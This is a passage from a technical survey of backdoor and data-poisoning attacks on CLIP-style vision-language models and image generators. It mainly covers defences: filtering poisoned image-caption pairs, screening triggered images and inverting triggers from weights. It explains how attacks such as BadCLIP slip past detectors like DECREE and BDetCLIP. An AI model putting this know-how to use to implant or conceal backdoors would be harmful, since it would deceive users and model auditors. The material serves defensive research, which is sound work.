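If the model had recognised 60% of the banana images, about its average for a class, failing on all of them would lower its overall accuracy by 0.06 points. That is less than the difference between the original model and Blended, and far below statistical noise. A paper could therefore report unchanged clean accuracy for a model that no longer recognises bananas.

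Errors in the other direction are nearly as easy to miss. A one-point drop in accuracy is a net loss of 500 images. The drop would be the same whether these were spread evenly, at half an image per class, which nobody would notice, or were all photos of other things that the model now labels "banana". In the second case, at least ten in every eleven images labelled "banana" would be wrong, because the test set has only 50 real bananas.

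A backdoor that draws images toward the text for "banana" may well make the model label clean photos of other things as bananas. This needn't lower recall for the class, the share of real bananas the model recognises, and could even raise it. A study therefore has to count both the bananas the model misses and the clean photos it wrongly labels as bananas. It should also check neighbouring classes, such as lemons for bananas or agarics for mushrooms, because a small shift is most likely to change the label of an image already near the boundary. For retrieval, the equivalent test is to search with captions about the target and check whether the right pictures still come first.

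Recall measured on only 50 images is imprecise. If the true recall is 60%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so a fall from 60% to 50% in one model would prove little. Researchers could collect more photos of the target class, or attack many different classes and average the change in recall on each model's target class. Sun and colleagues attacked four classes with BadCLIP, and clean accuracy was between 58.1% and 58.3% each time, but those figures are again averages over all 1,000 classes.

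Some studies of models other than CLIP have measured accuracy on individual classes. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) reports target-class accuracy for ordinary image classifiers, with clean models for comparison. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the poison had a negligible effect on accuracy, both overall and on the target class. This is reassuring, but it may not apply to most attacks on CLIP, which teach the model to match images of one class, such as dogs, with the text for another, such as "banana". The attack in this study adds its trigger only to images that really belong to the target class.

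*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) tests models that generate text about images. Its backdoor makes a model drop or replace the word "cat", and the study also measures how often this happens to words unrelated to the attack. For "bus", the rate was 7.4% in the clean model and 6.4% in the backdoored one. For "balcony", it was 20% in both. Words close to "cat" would be a harder test, since one would least expect damage to unrelated words.

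For CLIP, published figures give only rough limits on how much accuracy the target class loses. The models in *Beyond Native Success* classify CIFAR-10, where the target class, airplanes, makes up a tenth of the test images. After plain contrastive poisoning, clean accuracy averaged 97.8% over three runs, or about 220 errors in 10,000 images. Even if every error were a missed airplane, the model would still have recognised 78% of the 1,000 airplanes. So the target class did not collapse, but its accuracy could easily have fallen by several points with little effect on the overall figure. These models had probably also seen many labelled airplanes during fine-tuning, which would protect the class in a way that a handful of web captions would not.

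In a model backdoored with BadCLIP, Sun and colleagues found that adding an adversarial pattern to clean images raised the share labelled "mushroom" by 97.23 percentage points. The share without the pattern was therefore at most 2.77%. Mushrooms are one class in a thousand, so this limit still allows more than 20 false positives for every real mushroom. The actual share is probably much smaller, and the researchers must have known it to calculate the increase.

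### Drift without a trigger in image generators

Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, looked directly for damage around the target in image generators, which use a text encoder to turn a prompt into a picture. Most of their experiments concern the attack from *Rickrolling the Artist*, which fine-tunes the CLIP text encoder inside Stable Diffusion. A trigger character in the prompt then makes the generator apply a style the attacker chose, such as black and white.

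Chen and Zhu noticed that the style itself stopped working properly. Given the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat", with no trigger in it, the backdoored generator produced a colour picture. To find out whether this was systematic, they wrote 120 prompts that combined 20 subjects with six phrases for the target style, such as "grayscale photo". Another 120 prompts combined the same subjects with neutral phrases such as "studio photo". They then measured how far the backdoor had moved each prompt's embedding:

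$$\text{drift}(x) = 1 - \cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\, f_{\text{backdoored}}(x)\big).$$

Drift is 0 if the two encoders give the same direction. For the black-and-white attack, average drift was 9.43 times as large for prompts about the target style as for neutral ones. The ratio was 3.17 for an attack with a blurry style and 1.50 for an attack whose target was an object, a dog.

To test whether the drift mattered, Chen and Zhu generated pictures with the clean and backdoored models from the same random seeds. A separate, clean CLIP model scored how well each picture matched its prompt. In the black-and-white attack, scores for neutral prompts hardly changed, while those for black-and-white prompts fell, in some cases by 0.10, or about a third. The difference between the groups was significant ($t = -3.61$, $p < 0.001$). *Rickrolling the Artist* had reported only a small overall fall, from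 about 0.30 to 0.28. Chen and Zhu call the earlier impression of harmlessness a statistical illusion, because ordinary test sets contain very few prompts near the target. ImageNet, with its 50 banana images, has the same problem.

In the dog attack, the embeddings of prompts about dogs drifted somewhat more than those of neutral prompts, but the pictures didn't match the dog prompts measurably worse ($t = 0.21$, $p = 0.83$). Drift alone is therefore not evidence of harm. Chen and Zhu's figures give little support to their argument that serious failures remain among the worst-affected prompts. At the 5th percentile, the loss was 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for neutral ones. At the 1st percentile, the neutral prompts did slightly worse, but with 120 prompts in a group, that comparison rests on about one prompt from each.

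Their explanation of why damage gathers around the target starts from two competing demands on the encoder. Training pulls triggered prompts toward the target, while another part of the loss keeps clean prompts where they were. The target itself may therefore stay almost still while the space around it bends to make room. If $\Delta f(x)$ is the change in the embedding of prompt $x$, then for a prompt that differs from the target $x_0$ by a small amount $\delta$,

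$$\Delta f(x_0+\delta) \approx \Delta f(x_0) + J\,\delta,$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how quickly the change varies from one prompt to the next. A small $\Delta f(x_0)$ with a large $J$ would mean that the target looks healthy and its neighbours do not. When Chen and Zhu swapped one style phrase for a similar one, the change varied more around the target style than around neutral prompts, and it was concentrated in a few directions. They suggest that styles suffer more than objects because many different prompts share the same direction for a style.

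As a control, Chen and Zhu fine-tuned a clean encoder on ordinary captions and found little change in how well prompts matched pictures. However, they tested this encoder only on general prompts, not on black-and-white ones. Any fine-tuning might disturb phrases about style more than it disturbs "a photo of a cat". The comparison between the two groups of prompts can't rule this out, although the effect would have to be large to explain a ninefold difference.

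The point about averages applies fully to image triggers in CLIP, since it is only arithmetic, but the size of the damage probably doesn't carry over. In the generators, the attack modifies the text encoder, and the damaged inputs are prompts. With image triggers, the encoder swaps suggest that the image encoder changes most, so the inputs at risk would be clean photos of the target class and of things that resemble it. The usual targets are also objects, such as bananas and mushrooms, and the one object attack that Chen and Zhu ran on the text encoder did little measurable harm.

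Chen and Zhu did include one test on images, using an attack called Noisy Alignment on an encoder trained only on images. The target was the lorikeet, a kind of parrot. The embeddings of other birds drifted slightly more than those of lorikeets, and both drifted more than those of unrelated photos, as expected if the attack distorts the embedding space around the target. But two encoders can arrange the same photos in the same way at different orientations, so Chen and Zhu first had to rotate one set of embeddings to line up with the other. They chose the rotation that best fit the unrelated photos, which tends to make the drift of those photos look small and may explain some of the gap between them and the birds. Chen and Zhu also don't report whether the poisoned encoder became worse at recognising birds.

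## Detecting poisoned pairs and triggered images

*CLIP-Inspector* distinguishes three ways to detect a CLIP backdoor. Dataset-level detectors check image-text pairs for poisoning before training, input-level detectors check images for triggers as users submit them, and model-level detectors classify the whole model as clean or backdoored.

Detectors of poisoned pairs or triggered images give each item a suspicion score and flag items beyond a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned items flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items flagged. Both depend on the threshold, so researchers also report AUROC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate. It equals the probability that a random poisoned item is scored as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

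### Filtering by similarity

The simplest way to clean a dataset is to score every image-text pair with a clean CLIP model and discard the pairs with the lowest similarity. Most poisoned pairs score low under the clean model, though not under the backdoored one. The defender needs only the dataset and the clean model, and doesn't have to train anything.

Chen and colleagues trace this approach to *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022), which studied poisoning without triggers. One of its attacks pairs captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes in the training data, so that a search for sheep returns aeroplanes. Every poisoned pair in such an attack is mismatched, which is the best case for a similarity filter.

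Clean pairs in web data can also match badly. In CC3M, some links now lead to a placeholder that reads "this image is no longer available", while the original caption remains in the dataset. But some poisoned pairs match fairly well. The caption is true in a label-consistent attack, and a false caption can fit by chance if the attacker picks a photo with fruit in it. In Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP, the trigger raises the similarity between the image and the caption.

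Chen and colleagues measured the overlap on CC3M with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned. For a plain visible patch, the similarity score had an AUROC of 0.9964, which means that on average 0.36% of clean pairs looked more suspicious than a given poisoned pair. But to catch every poisoned pair, the filter also had to flag 34% of the clean ones. This figure is much higher because it depends entirely on the least suspicious poisoned pair. AUROC fell to 0.90 for BadCLIP and 0.79 for the label-consistent attack.

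*Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) proposes SafeCLIP, a variant that needs no separate clean model. It first trains on images and captions separately for five passes through the data, grouping similar images together and similar captions together without matching any image with its own caption. It then does one pass of image-text training, so the model is trained on the false pairings only briefly before the filter runs. Huang, Erfani and colleagues later found uneven results in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, SafeCLIP's detection step had AUROCs from 0.46 to 0.86 across ten attacks.

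### CASCADE

Chen and colleagues designed CASCADE, published in August 2026, to sort out the pairs in the overlap. Its two stages both use encoders pretrained on other data. The defender needs the full dataset but doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class.

The first stage estimates what a matching caption would look like. It borrows a small network from ClipCap, an image-captioning program, to convert the image embedding $u$ into a vector $g$ in the text space. If $v$ is the embedding of the actual caption, the consistency score is

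$$\Delta = \left|\cos(u,g) - u\cdot v\right|.$$

Despite the score's name, a low value means that the image and caption are consistent. In a made-up example, an unusual but correctly captioned photo has a similarity of only 0.19 with its caption, so a plain similarity filter might discard it. Its similarity to the generated vector is 0.21, so $\Delta$ is only 0.02 and the pair looks clean. A triggered dog photo with a similarity of 0.17 to its banana caption and 0.29 to the generated vector has a $\Delta$ of 0.12. Because $\Delta$ is a difference, it can stay low for an image that matches every text poorly.

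CASCADE then fits a Gaussian mixture model, a sum of three bell curves, to the scores of all the pairs. It accepts a pair as clean if the probability that it belongs to the lowest-scoring curve is above 0.8. It treats the 100 pairs with the highest scores as poisoned, and in tests on eight attacks, 92% to 98% of them were. It leaves all other pairs undecided, and there are evidently many of them, because a model trained only on the accepted pairs had a clean accuracy of just 30%.

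The second stage sorts the undecided pairs by their captions alone. Poisoned captions all name the target class, so their embeddings lie close together. For each undecided caption, CASCADE computes a nonconformity score, which is low if the caption resembles the captions of the 100 suspects:

$$A(t) = 1 - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} v\cdot v_i.$$

It scores each suspect caption in the same way against the other 99, giving $A_1,\dots,A_{100}$, and then calculates

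$$p = \frac{1 + \text{the number of suspects with } A_i \ge A(t)}{101}.$$

This is a conformal test, which uses a new case's rank among reference cases and assumes nothing about the shape of their distribution. If only two suspects fit the group as badly as the new caption, $p$ is 3/101, or about 0.03. That is below a cut-off of 0.05, so CASCADE accepts the pair as clean. A banana caption in the middle of the group has a large $p$, so CASCADE flags it.

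The test's guarantee limits how many poisoned pairs are missed, but not how many clean pairs are flagged. With a cut-off of 0.05, at most 5% of poisoned pairs should pass as clean if the suspects are a random sample of the poisoned pairs. This assumption, which Chen and colleagues call idealised, doesn't quite hold, because CASCADE picks the worst-matched pairs as suspects and a few of those are clean.

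Even a valid guarantee wouldn't ensure the attack fails. If 5,000 pairs are poisoned, missing 5% of them leaves 250 in the data, and Bansal and colleagues needed 75 to reach a 95% attack success rate when training from scratch. In practice, CASCADE did better than the guarantee. At the same poisoning rate, it missed at most 1.8% of the poisoned pairs in five attacks, and none of those attacks worked on a model fine-tuned on the filtered data.

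The table compares CASCADE with the plain similarity score. "FPR" is the share of clean pairs flagged when the threshold is loose enough to catch every poisoned pair.

| Attack | Similarity: FPR (%) | Similarity: AUROC | CASCADE: FPR (%) | CASCADE: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 34.11 | 0.9964 | 3.54 | 0.9999 |
| Blended | 29.11 | 0.9948 | 3.20 | 0.9999 |
| WaNet | 49.01 | 0.9936 | 3.63 | 0.9999 |
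| Label-consistent | 40.26 | 0.7864 | 11.51 | 0.9453 |
| BadCLIP (Liang and colleagues) | 64.77 | 0.9010 | 15.44 | 0.9358 |
| Average of nine attacks | 45.84 | 0.9614 | 5.79 | 0.9867 |

After fine-tuning on the filtered data, the average attack success rate was 0.12%, compared with 80.4% without a defence. Clean accuracy was 58.2%, against 58.9%.

CASCADE depends on poisoned captions not fitting their images and resembling one another. A label-consistent attack removes the mismatch, and making the captions as varied as ordinary ones would remove the resemblance. BadCLIP weakens both, because its trigger matches the target text even in a clean model and its captions are natural descriptions. Yet CASCADE's AUROC for BadCLIP rose to 0.993 when the target class was volcano instead of banana, and Chen and colleagues don't explain why. In their tests of three attacks built with knowledge of CASCADE,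 AUROC was 0.94 to 0.96, and 8% to 11% of triggered images were still classified as the target class after filtering.

The second stage's false alarms may fall disproportionately on genuine pairs from the target class. A genuine caption about bananas also resembles the suspect captions, so a real banana photo is safe only if the first stage has already accepted it. Chen and colleagues don't report which clean pairs CASCADE removes, and the loss would hardly change average accuracy on ImageNet.

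### What a 5.79% false positive rate means

A false positive rate of 5.79% sounds low, but clean pairs vastly outnumber poisoned ones. In a dataset of one million pairs with 0.5% poisoned, 5,000 pairs are poisoned and 995,000 are clean. Catching all 5,000 then produces

$$0.0579 \times 995{,}000 \approx 57{,}600$$

false alarms. Only 8% of the flagged pairs are poisoned. At the 0.01% rate that Carlini and Terzis used, the dataset would contain 100 poisoned pairs, and the same false positive rate would give nearly 580 false alarms for each of them.

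Whether this matters depends on what the defender does with the flagged pairs. Discarding them all removes about 6% of the data, which does little harm if the clean pairs among them are a representative sample or are poor pairs anyway. Checking them by hand means looking at more than 62,000 pairs. A flagged pair is very weak evidence that anyone attacked the dataset, since a detector with this false positive rate would flag about 58,000 pairs in a million even if none were poisoned.

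Most of the false alarms come from trying to catch every poisoned pair. For BadNets, CASCADE's AUROC of 0.9999 implies that, on average, only about 100 of the 995,000 clean pairs look more suspicious than a given poisoned pair. Yet catching all 5,000 poisoned pairs produces about 35,000 false alarms. A defender who could tolerate missing a few would have far fewer false alarms, but choosing the detection threshold would require knowing how many poisoned pairs the attack needs.

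### Looking for isolated images

Huang and colleagues detect poisoned pairs by training CLIP on the suspect data and measuring how isolated each training image is in the backdoored model's embedding space. The method relies on the tendency of triggered images to cluster together, away from clean images.

When poisoning is rare, a triggered image looks isolated even from its own group. In a random batch of 2,048 pairs with 0.01% poisoned, a poisoned pair has an 81% chance of being the only one. Its nearest neighbours are then clean and relatively far away. Let $r_k(x)$ be the distance from image $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the batch, and let $N_k(x)$ be the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours, which can be images or texts. The simplified local outlier factor is

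$$\text{SLOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)} \frac{r_k(x)}{r_k(o)}.$$

A value near 1 means $x$ has about as much space around it as its neighbours do. If $x$ is 0.9 from its $k$-th neighbour and its neighbours are each 0.6 from theirs, the value is 1.5. A refinement called DAO (dimensionality-aware outlier detection) raises each ratio to a power that depends on how many dimensions the data locally occupy.

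With a ResNet-50 image encoder and $k = 16$, DAO's AUROC ranged from 0.97 to 0.9996 across ten attacks. With a Vision Transformer, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.98. To catch 95% of pairs poisoned with a visible patch, DAO also had to flag 0.28% of clean pairs with the ResNet and 30% with the Vision Transformer, although the poisoning rates differed. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering the data with a ResNet and then training any encoder on what remains.

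In one test, discarding the most isolated 10% of pairs and training again from scratch removed most of the backdoors. However, a trigger that imitates a photo filter still worked 9.6% of the time, and an attack with three triggers and several target classes worked 15% of the time.

Scoring CC3M takes only 15 minutes on four GPUs, but training the model needed for the scores takes roughly 100 GPU-hours. The defender must also control training and have the whole dataset.

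Triggered images stop looking isolated once they are common enough to be one another's neighbours. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a batch of 2,048 contains about 205 of them, and DAO's AUROC fell to 0.65. Enlarging the neighbourhood to $k = 256$ restored it to 0.9998. Such a high poisoning rate is unlikely in a web-scale dataset. The label-consistent attack, in which triggered images really show the target class, is a more realistic difficulty. It gave the lowest AUROC with both encoders, although the attack succeeded only 19% of the time with the Vision Transformer.

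When Huang and colleagues inspected the most isolated images in the unpoisoned CC3M dataset, the false alarms included placeholders for missing pictures and 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake that all had the same caption. They suspected that the cake pictures acted as an accidental backdoor, so they searched two models for a pattern that would match the caption. When pasted onto ImageNet photos, the patterns worked 92% of the time in their own model and 99% in a public one trained on a larger web dataset. These rates were much higher than the 45% and 13% that the same search achieved in the same two models for an ordinary class, great white shark. The shark results still show that a search can produce a fairly effective pattern without a backdoor.

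Chen and colleagues report that CASCADE beats DAO, with an average AUROC of 0.987 against 0.929, but some of the DAO figures can't be right. For BadNets, they report that DAO caught every poisoned pair while flagging 2.06% of clean ones. That implies an AUROC of at least 0.9794, but they report 0.9527. Huang and colleagues obtained the same value with a Vision Transformer, and the values for three other attacks also match theirs, although Chen and colleagues say they used a ResNet-50. Huang and colleagues' ResNet-50 values for the same four triggers are all above 0.996. The comparison therefore doesn't establish which method ranks pairs better.

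Even in Chen and colleagues' results, DAO did better than CASCADE on BadCLIP, flagging 8.7% of clean pairs at full detection compared with CASCADE's 15.4%. This makes sense if BadCLIP's triggered images still form a separate group after training, since DAO doesn't need the caption to mismatch the image.

### Patterns shared across the dataset

Similarity and density both describe one pair at a time. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *TraceGuard* that clean and poisoned scores can overlap for this reason. A poisoned pair may look ordinary on its own, but the poisoned pairs must together push the model toward the same target, so they should have something in common.

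TraceGuard, published in September 2026, looks for such patterns with fixed, publicly available encoders. One of its six measures compares a caption with the captions of similar images:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N(i)} v_i\cdot v_j,$$

where $N(i)$ contains the $k$ images most similar to image $i$. Under a clean encoder, the neighbours of a triggered dog photo should mostly be other dog photos, whose captions mention dogs. A banana caption has little in common with them, so $S(i)$ is low. Another measure deletes short phrases from the caption and records how much $S(i)$ improves. Deleting "banana" should help a poisoned caption. A third counts how often the caption's phrases recur in the dataset. TraceGuard ranks all the pairs by each measure, looks for pairs near the top of several rankings, and decides from the data how many to remove.

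Across 19 attack set-ups, some on models that generate text, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. In the million-pair example, it would miss 80 poisoned pairs and discard about 53,700 clean ones, much like CASCADE. Unlike CASCADE's figure at full detection, these rates come from a threshold that TraceGuard sets without information about which pairs are poisoned. In 13 of the 19 set-ups, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time after training on the filtered data.

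Natural captions, like poisoned ones, repeat phrases and sometimes mismatch their images. When Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard on unpoisoned datasets, it still removed pairs. It also missed some attacks designed with full knowledge of the method.

### Changing the class descriptions

Someone who receives a finished model is too late to clean its training data but can still screen each image before trusting the label. BDetCLIP (Niu et al., 2024) does this using only image and text embeddings, so it also works through an online service that hides the model's weights.

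The method uses the finding that changing the class texts alters a triggered image's similarities to them much less than a clean image's, perhaps because the trigger is a simple pattern with no meaning that a description could capture. For every class, a language model writes several accurate descriptions, such as the colour and body shape of a goldfish. It also writes an irrelevant sentence, such as one about sunlight on a city street, to add to the usual short prompt.

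For class $c$, let $d_c$ be the average embedding of the accurate descriptions, scaled to length one, and let $r_c$ be the embedding of the text with the irrelevant sentence. The score of an image with embedding $u$ is

$$\Omega(x) = \sum_c \left(u\cdot d_c - u\cdot r_c\right) = u\cdot w, \qquad w = \sum_c (d_c - r_c),$$

and BDetCLIP flags the image if $\Omega(x)$ is below a threshold. The form on the right follows because $u$ is the same in every term. The vector $w$ doesn't depend on the image, so BDetCLIP amounts to checking how far each embedding points in one fixed direction. This makes it fast: screening 50,000 images took just over three minutes. It also means that the method can only work if triggered and clean images differ along that particular direction.

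The defender scores a small set of clean images and uses the lowest score as the threshold. With 99 such images, a new clean image of the same kind has about a 1% chance of scoring below the threshold and causing a false alarm.

Niu and colleagues tested BDetCLIP on ImageNet and two smaller datasets, Food-101 (dishes) and Caltech-101 (objects). The table gives AUROCs for two triggers with a ResNet-50 image encoder.

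| Dataset | Target class | Visible patch | Blended pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ant | 0.990 | 0.943 |
| ImageNet | Banana | 0.930 | 0.932 |
| ImageNet | Basketball | 0.984 | 0.932 |
| Food-101 | Baklava | 0.941 | 0.977 |
| Caltech-101 | Dalmatian | 0.977 | 0.989 |

In these tests, 30% of the images had a trigger. Raising the share to 50% or 70% hardly changed the AUROC, as expected, but the share does affect what fraction of alarms are false. If one image in a thousand has a trigger and the false positive rate is 1%, a detector that catches every trigger still raises about ten false alarms for every true one.

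Detection also depends on the wording of the texts. In a separate test, the AUROC for the blended pattern fell from 0.887 to 0.644 when the irrelevant sentences had up to 30 words instead of 10. Niu and colleagues think that longer sentences weaken the influence of the class name, so that even a triggered image's similarities to the texts change.

BDetCLIP did poorly against Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP, with an AUROC of 0.694. STRIP, an older method that overlays other pictures on the image and checks whether the label changes, reached 0.794. Because BadCLIP's trigger is not an arbitrary pattern, triggered images may respond to changes in the descriptions much as clean images do, although nobody has tested this explanation. After the CleanCLIP defence partly repaired the model, the attack still worked 90% of the time, but BDetCLIP's AUROC rose to 0.909, so using the two together helps.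 Niu and colleagues left testing against attacks designed to defeat BDetCLIP to future work.

### Masking parts of the image

If the trigger is a small patch, covering it should undo the attack. CLIPGuard, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy published in September 2026, searches for such a patch and paints over it. Like BDetCLIP, it only queries the model and doesn't need its weights.

CLIPGuard divides the image into a grid, masks one cell at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. A separate program outlines objects and shapes in the cells that matter most. For each outlined region, CLIPGuard fills the gap with plausible background and computes

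$$\text{Score} = \alpha\,\lVert u' - u\rVert + \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{t\in T}\left(u\cdot v_t - u'\cdot v_t\right),$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are the embeddings before and after the repair, $T$ contains the $k$ texts that best matched the original image, $v_t$ is the embedding of text $t$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The first part measures how far the embedding moves, and the second how much similarity the image loses with its best-matching texts. If the score is above a threshold, CLIPGuard keeps the repair and classifies the repaired image.

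The main object in a clean photo can also score highly, so the threshold has to distinguish it from a trigger. Covering the trigger on a dog photo might lower its similarity with "banana" from 0.27 to 0.18. Covering the dog in a clean photo might lower its similarity with "dog" from 0.28 to 0.18, a larger drop. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy say that the method needs no clean validation data, but they also say the threshold for selecting grid cells depends on the dataset, and they don't explain how a user would set it for a new one.

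CLIPGuard was tested on a Vision Transformer, using STL-10 and a dataset described as ImageNet. The table averages results over four older attacks, including a visible patch and a blended pattern, and three newer ones, including BadCLIP.

| Test set | Attacks | CA before (%) | CA after (%) | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | Older | 90.04 | 83.95 | 98.41 | 3.22 |
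| STL-10 | Newer | 88.87 | 83.40 | 96.64 | 3.49 |
| ImageNet | Older | 58.26 | 54.69 | 98.07 | 4.18 |
| ImageNet | Newer | 58.06 | 55.01 | 97.42 | 3.15 |

The attacks nearly always fail after the repair, but clean accuracy drops by 3 to 6 points, probably because the repair also paints over parts of clean images. The paper gives no AUROC or false positive rate, so it isn't clear how many clean images CLIPGuard alters.

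The ImageNet figures are hard to interpret. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe the test set as Imagenette, which has ten easy classes, yet the undefended models get only about 58% right, a typical result for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The undefended BadCLIP model's accuracy of 58.60% and attack success rate of 98.80% also nearly match what Liang and colleagues found on the full set with a different encoder. The STL-10 results don't have this problem.

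The models were also trained with triggers in 10% of their images, compared with the usual 0.3%. CLIPGuard worked about equally well at rates from 5% to 20%, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy didn't test lower rates. A lightly poisoned model might react less strongly to its trigger, which would make the right region harder to find.

CLIPGuard relies on the trigger being local, but a pattern spread over the whole image has no single region to remove. Among the four older attacks, the blended pattern had the highest success rate after the repair on both test sets, though it was only about 6%. Repainting a few regions may disturb a faint pattern enough to break it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy don't report which regions CLIPGuard removed from those images, so it isn't clear whether it located the trigger or painted over enough of the picture to break it.

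## Finding the implanted alignment in a suspect model

Someone who downloads a CLIP model may have neither the training data nor a triggered image to inspect. But the weights are enough for trigger inversion, a search for an image pattern that behaves like a trigger. If adding a small or faint pattern makes the model match almost any photo with the same text, the model probably has a backdoor.

### Why a defender can't check every class

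Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, checks an ordinary classifier for backdoors by searching, for each class, for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign that class to every image. A backdoor's target class needs a much smaller pattern than most classes do, because the model learned a shortcut to it during training.

With CLIP, the user supplies the class names after training, so a detector that checks only those classes can miss a backdoor whose target is not among them. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) backdoored a small image encoder so that triggered images matched a photo of the digit one, then trained three classifiers on its embeddings. Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in the classifier for house-number digits, with an anomaly index of 2.18 against a threshold of 2. It missed the backdoor in the classifiers for traffic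 signs and STL10, where the index was 1.49 and 1.23.

A defender could search a very long list of possible target texts. *CLIP-Inspector*, which searches class by class, takes just under an hour for 50 classes on one A100 GPU. At that speed, 1,000 classes would take up to 20 hours and 100,000 words nearly 12 weeks. A list of single words would still miss targets that are phrases, and 10,000 common words can form 100 million two-word phrases. A longer list also raises the chance of wrongly suspecting a class that isn't the target.

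### DECREE: a small pattern that makes images alike

DECREE, a method from Feng and colleagues, avoids the problem by ignoring text. It relies on triggered images having similar embeddings in a backdoored encoder. In a clean encoder trained on CIFAR-10, the average similarity among 1,024 random images was 0.22, and adding a trigger raised it only to 0.29. In a backdoored encoder, the trigger raised it from 0.24 to 0.99.

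DECREE searches for the smallest pattern with this effect. Let $P$ be the pattern and $a$ the mask, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that gives the share of each pixel the pattern replaces. The altered image is

$$\hat{x} = (1-a)\odot x + a\odot P,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. For an image encoder $f$ and images of $H \times W$ pixels, the search is

$$\min_{a,P}\ \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} a_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname*{average}_{x,\,x'}\ \cos\big(f(\hat{x}), f(\hat{x}')\big) > 0.99,$$

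with the average taken over pairs of images in a batch. The quantity on the left is the normalised size, the share of the image that the pattern replaces. If it is below 0.1, DECREE flags the encoder. In a 224 × 224 image, that limit is the area of a square about 71 pixels wide.

In the main tests, DECREE flagged 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and 2 of 111 clean ones. All three misses were among the 36 CLIP encoders with text as the target. Feng and colleagues explain that a text target usually consists of several sentences, so triggered images cluster less tightly than around a single reference photo. They tested only strong backdoors and report that DECREE may fail when the trigger covers the whole image or the attack is stealthier.

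Liang and colleagues later ran DECREE on a clean CLIP model and on models with five different backdoors.

| Model | Normalised size | DECREE's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clean CLIP | 0.167 | Clean |
| BadCLIP | 0.136 | Clean |
| BadEncoder | 0.054 | Backdoored |
| Carlini and Terzis's attack | 0.054 | Backdoored |
| Blended | 0.048 | Backdoored |
| TrojVQA | 0.017 | Backdoored |

A model backdoored with BadCLIP passes as clean when tested with DECREE. The pattern DECREE found for it was scattered across the whole image, like the clean model's, while the patterns for the other attacks were more concentrated.

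BadCLIP's real trigger covers about 0.5% of the image, so a pattern of size 0.005 is enough to activate the backdoor. DECREE returned a pattern 27 times as large. Either its search missed the patch, or the patch doesn't make images similar enough to meet the 0.99 requirement. The second explanation is plausible because images can match the same text without being close to one another.

Even a plain attack can work without meeting DECREE's requirement. Carlini and Terzis's own model, for example, had a similarity of 0.78. DECREE can still catch such an attack if some other small pattern brings the images closer together, which may have happened in Liang and colleagues' test.

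A threshold of 0.15 would have caught BadCLIP, but one clean reading of 0.167 isn't enough to estimate how many clean models would also fall below 0.15. The normal range also depends on the encoder. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025), DECREE missed a newer attack. The patterns it found had sizes of 0.220 for a CLIP encoder and 0.498 for EVA, another image encoder, both close to the readings for the corresponding clean encoders. For DECREE to flag them, the patterns would have to be about half as large for CLIP and a fifth as large for EVA.

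Comparing a suspect encoder with clean ones of the same type would make more sense than using the fixed threshold, but some work still uses it, for example *Poison-then-Hide* (2026). Newer attacks also challenge other kinds of defence. Liang and colleagues report that their 2026 attack, BadCLIP++, kept a success rate above 99.9% against nineteen defences.

### InverTune: finding the target with an adversarial pattern

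InverTune, Sun and colleagues' defence, first identifies the target class, then reconstructs a trigger, and finally uses that trigger to repair the model. To identify the target, it makes a universal adversarial perturbation, the same kind of untargeted pattern as in Sun and colleagues' similarity measurements. If $y$ is the true class of image $x$, the search for the pattern $r$ solves

$$\max_{r}\ \operatorname*{average}_{x}\Big[\max_{k\neq y} s(x+r,\,t_k) - s(x+r,\,t_y)\Big],$$

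with a limit on the strength of $r$. The bracket is the lead of the best wrong text over the right one. In a backdoored model, the target text should be the easiest wrong answer to reach from most images, so the pattern tends to push them there.

InverTune then compares the model's predictions with and without the pattern and chooses the class whose share of the predictions has grown most:

$$c^* = \arg\max_c\,\big[P_{\text{adv}}(c) - P_{\text{clean}}(c)\big].$$

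In a BadCLIP model with "mushroom" as its target, the pattern increased the number of images labelled "mushroom" from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000. The table gives the results for all six attacks, each with the same target.

| Attack | Rise for "mushroom" (points) | Next largest rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 97.23 | 2.13 (agaric) |
| Blended | 61.06 | 4.76 (doormat) |
| BadNets | 39.93 | 23.28 (echidna) |
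| SIG | 37.40 | 17.59 (agaric) |
| WaNet | 26.38 | 25.99 (agaric) |
| BadEncoder | 4.20 | 0.58 (pillow) |

The method picked the right class every time except when only about 50 pairs, or 0.01% of the data, were poisoned, and that attack worked just 1.3% of the time. The result was clearest for BadCLIP, which DECREE missed. For WaNet, "mushroom" and "agaric", a group of mushrooms, nearly tied.

This step alone can't show whether a model has a backdoor, because some class always has the largest rise. When Sun and colleagues tried it on a clean CLIP model, the top class changed from run to run, and was "wool" in one and "desktop computer" in another. Repeating the search and checking whether it finds the same class each time might therefore work as a detector. Sun and colleagues suggest that the contrast between clean and backdoored models could help with detection, but they don't develop it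 into a test.

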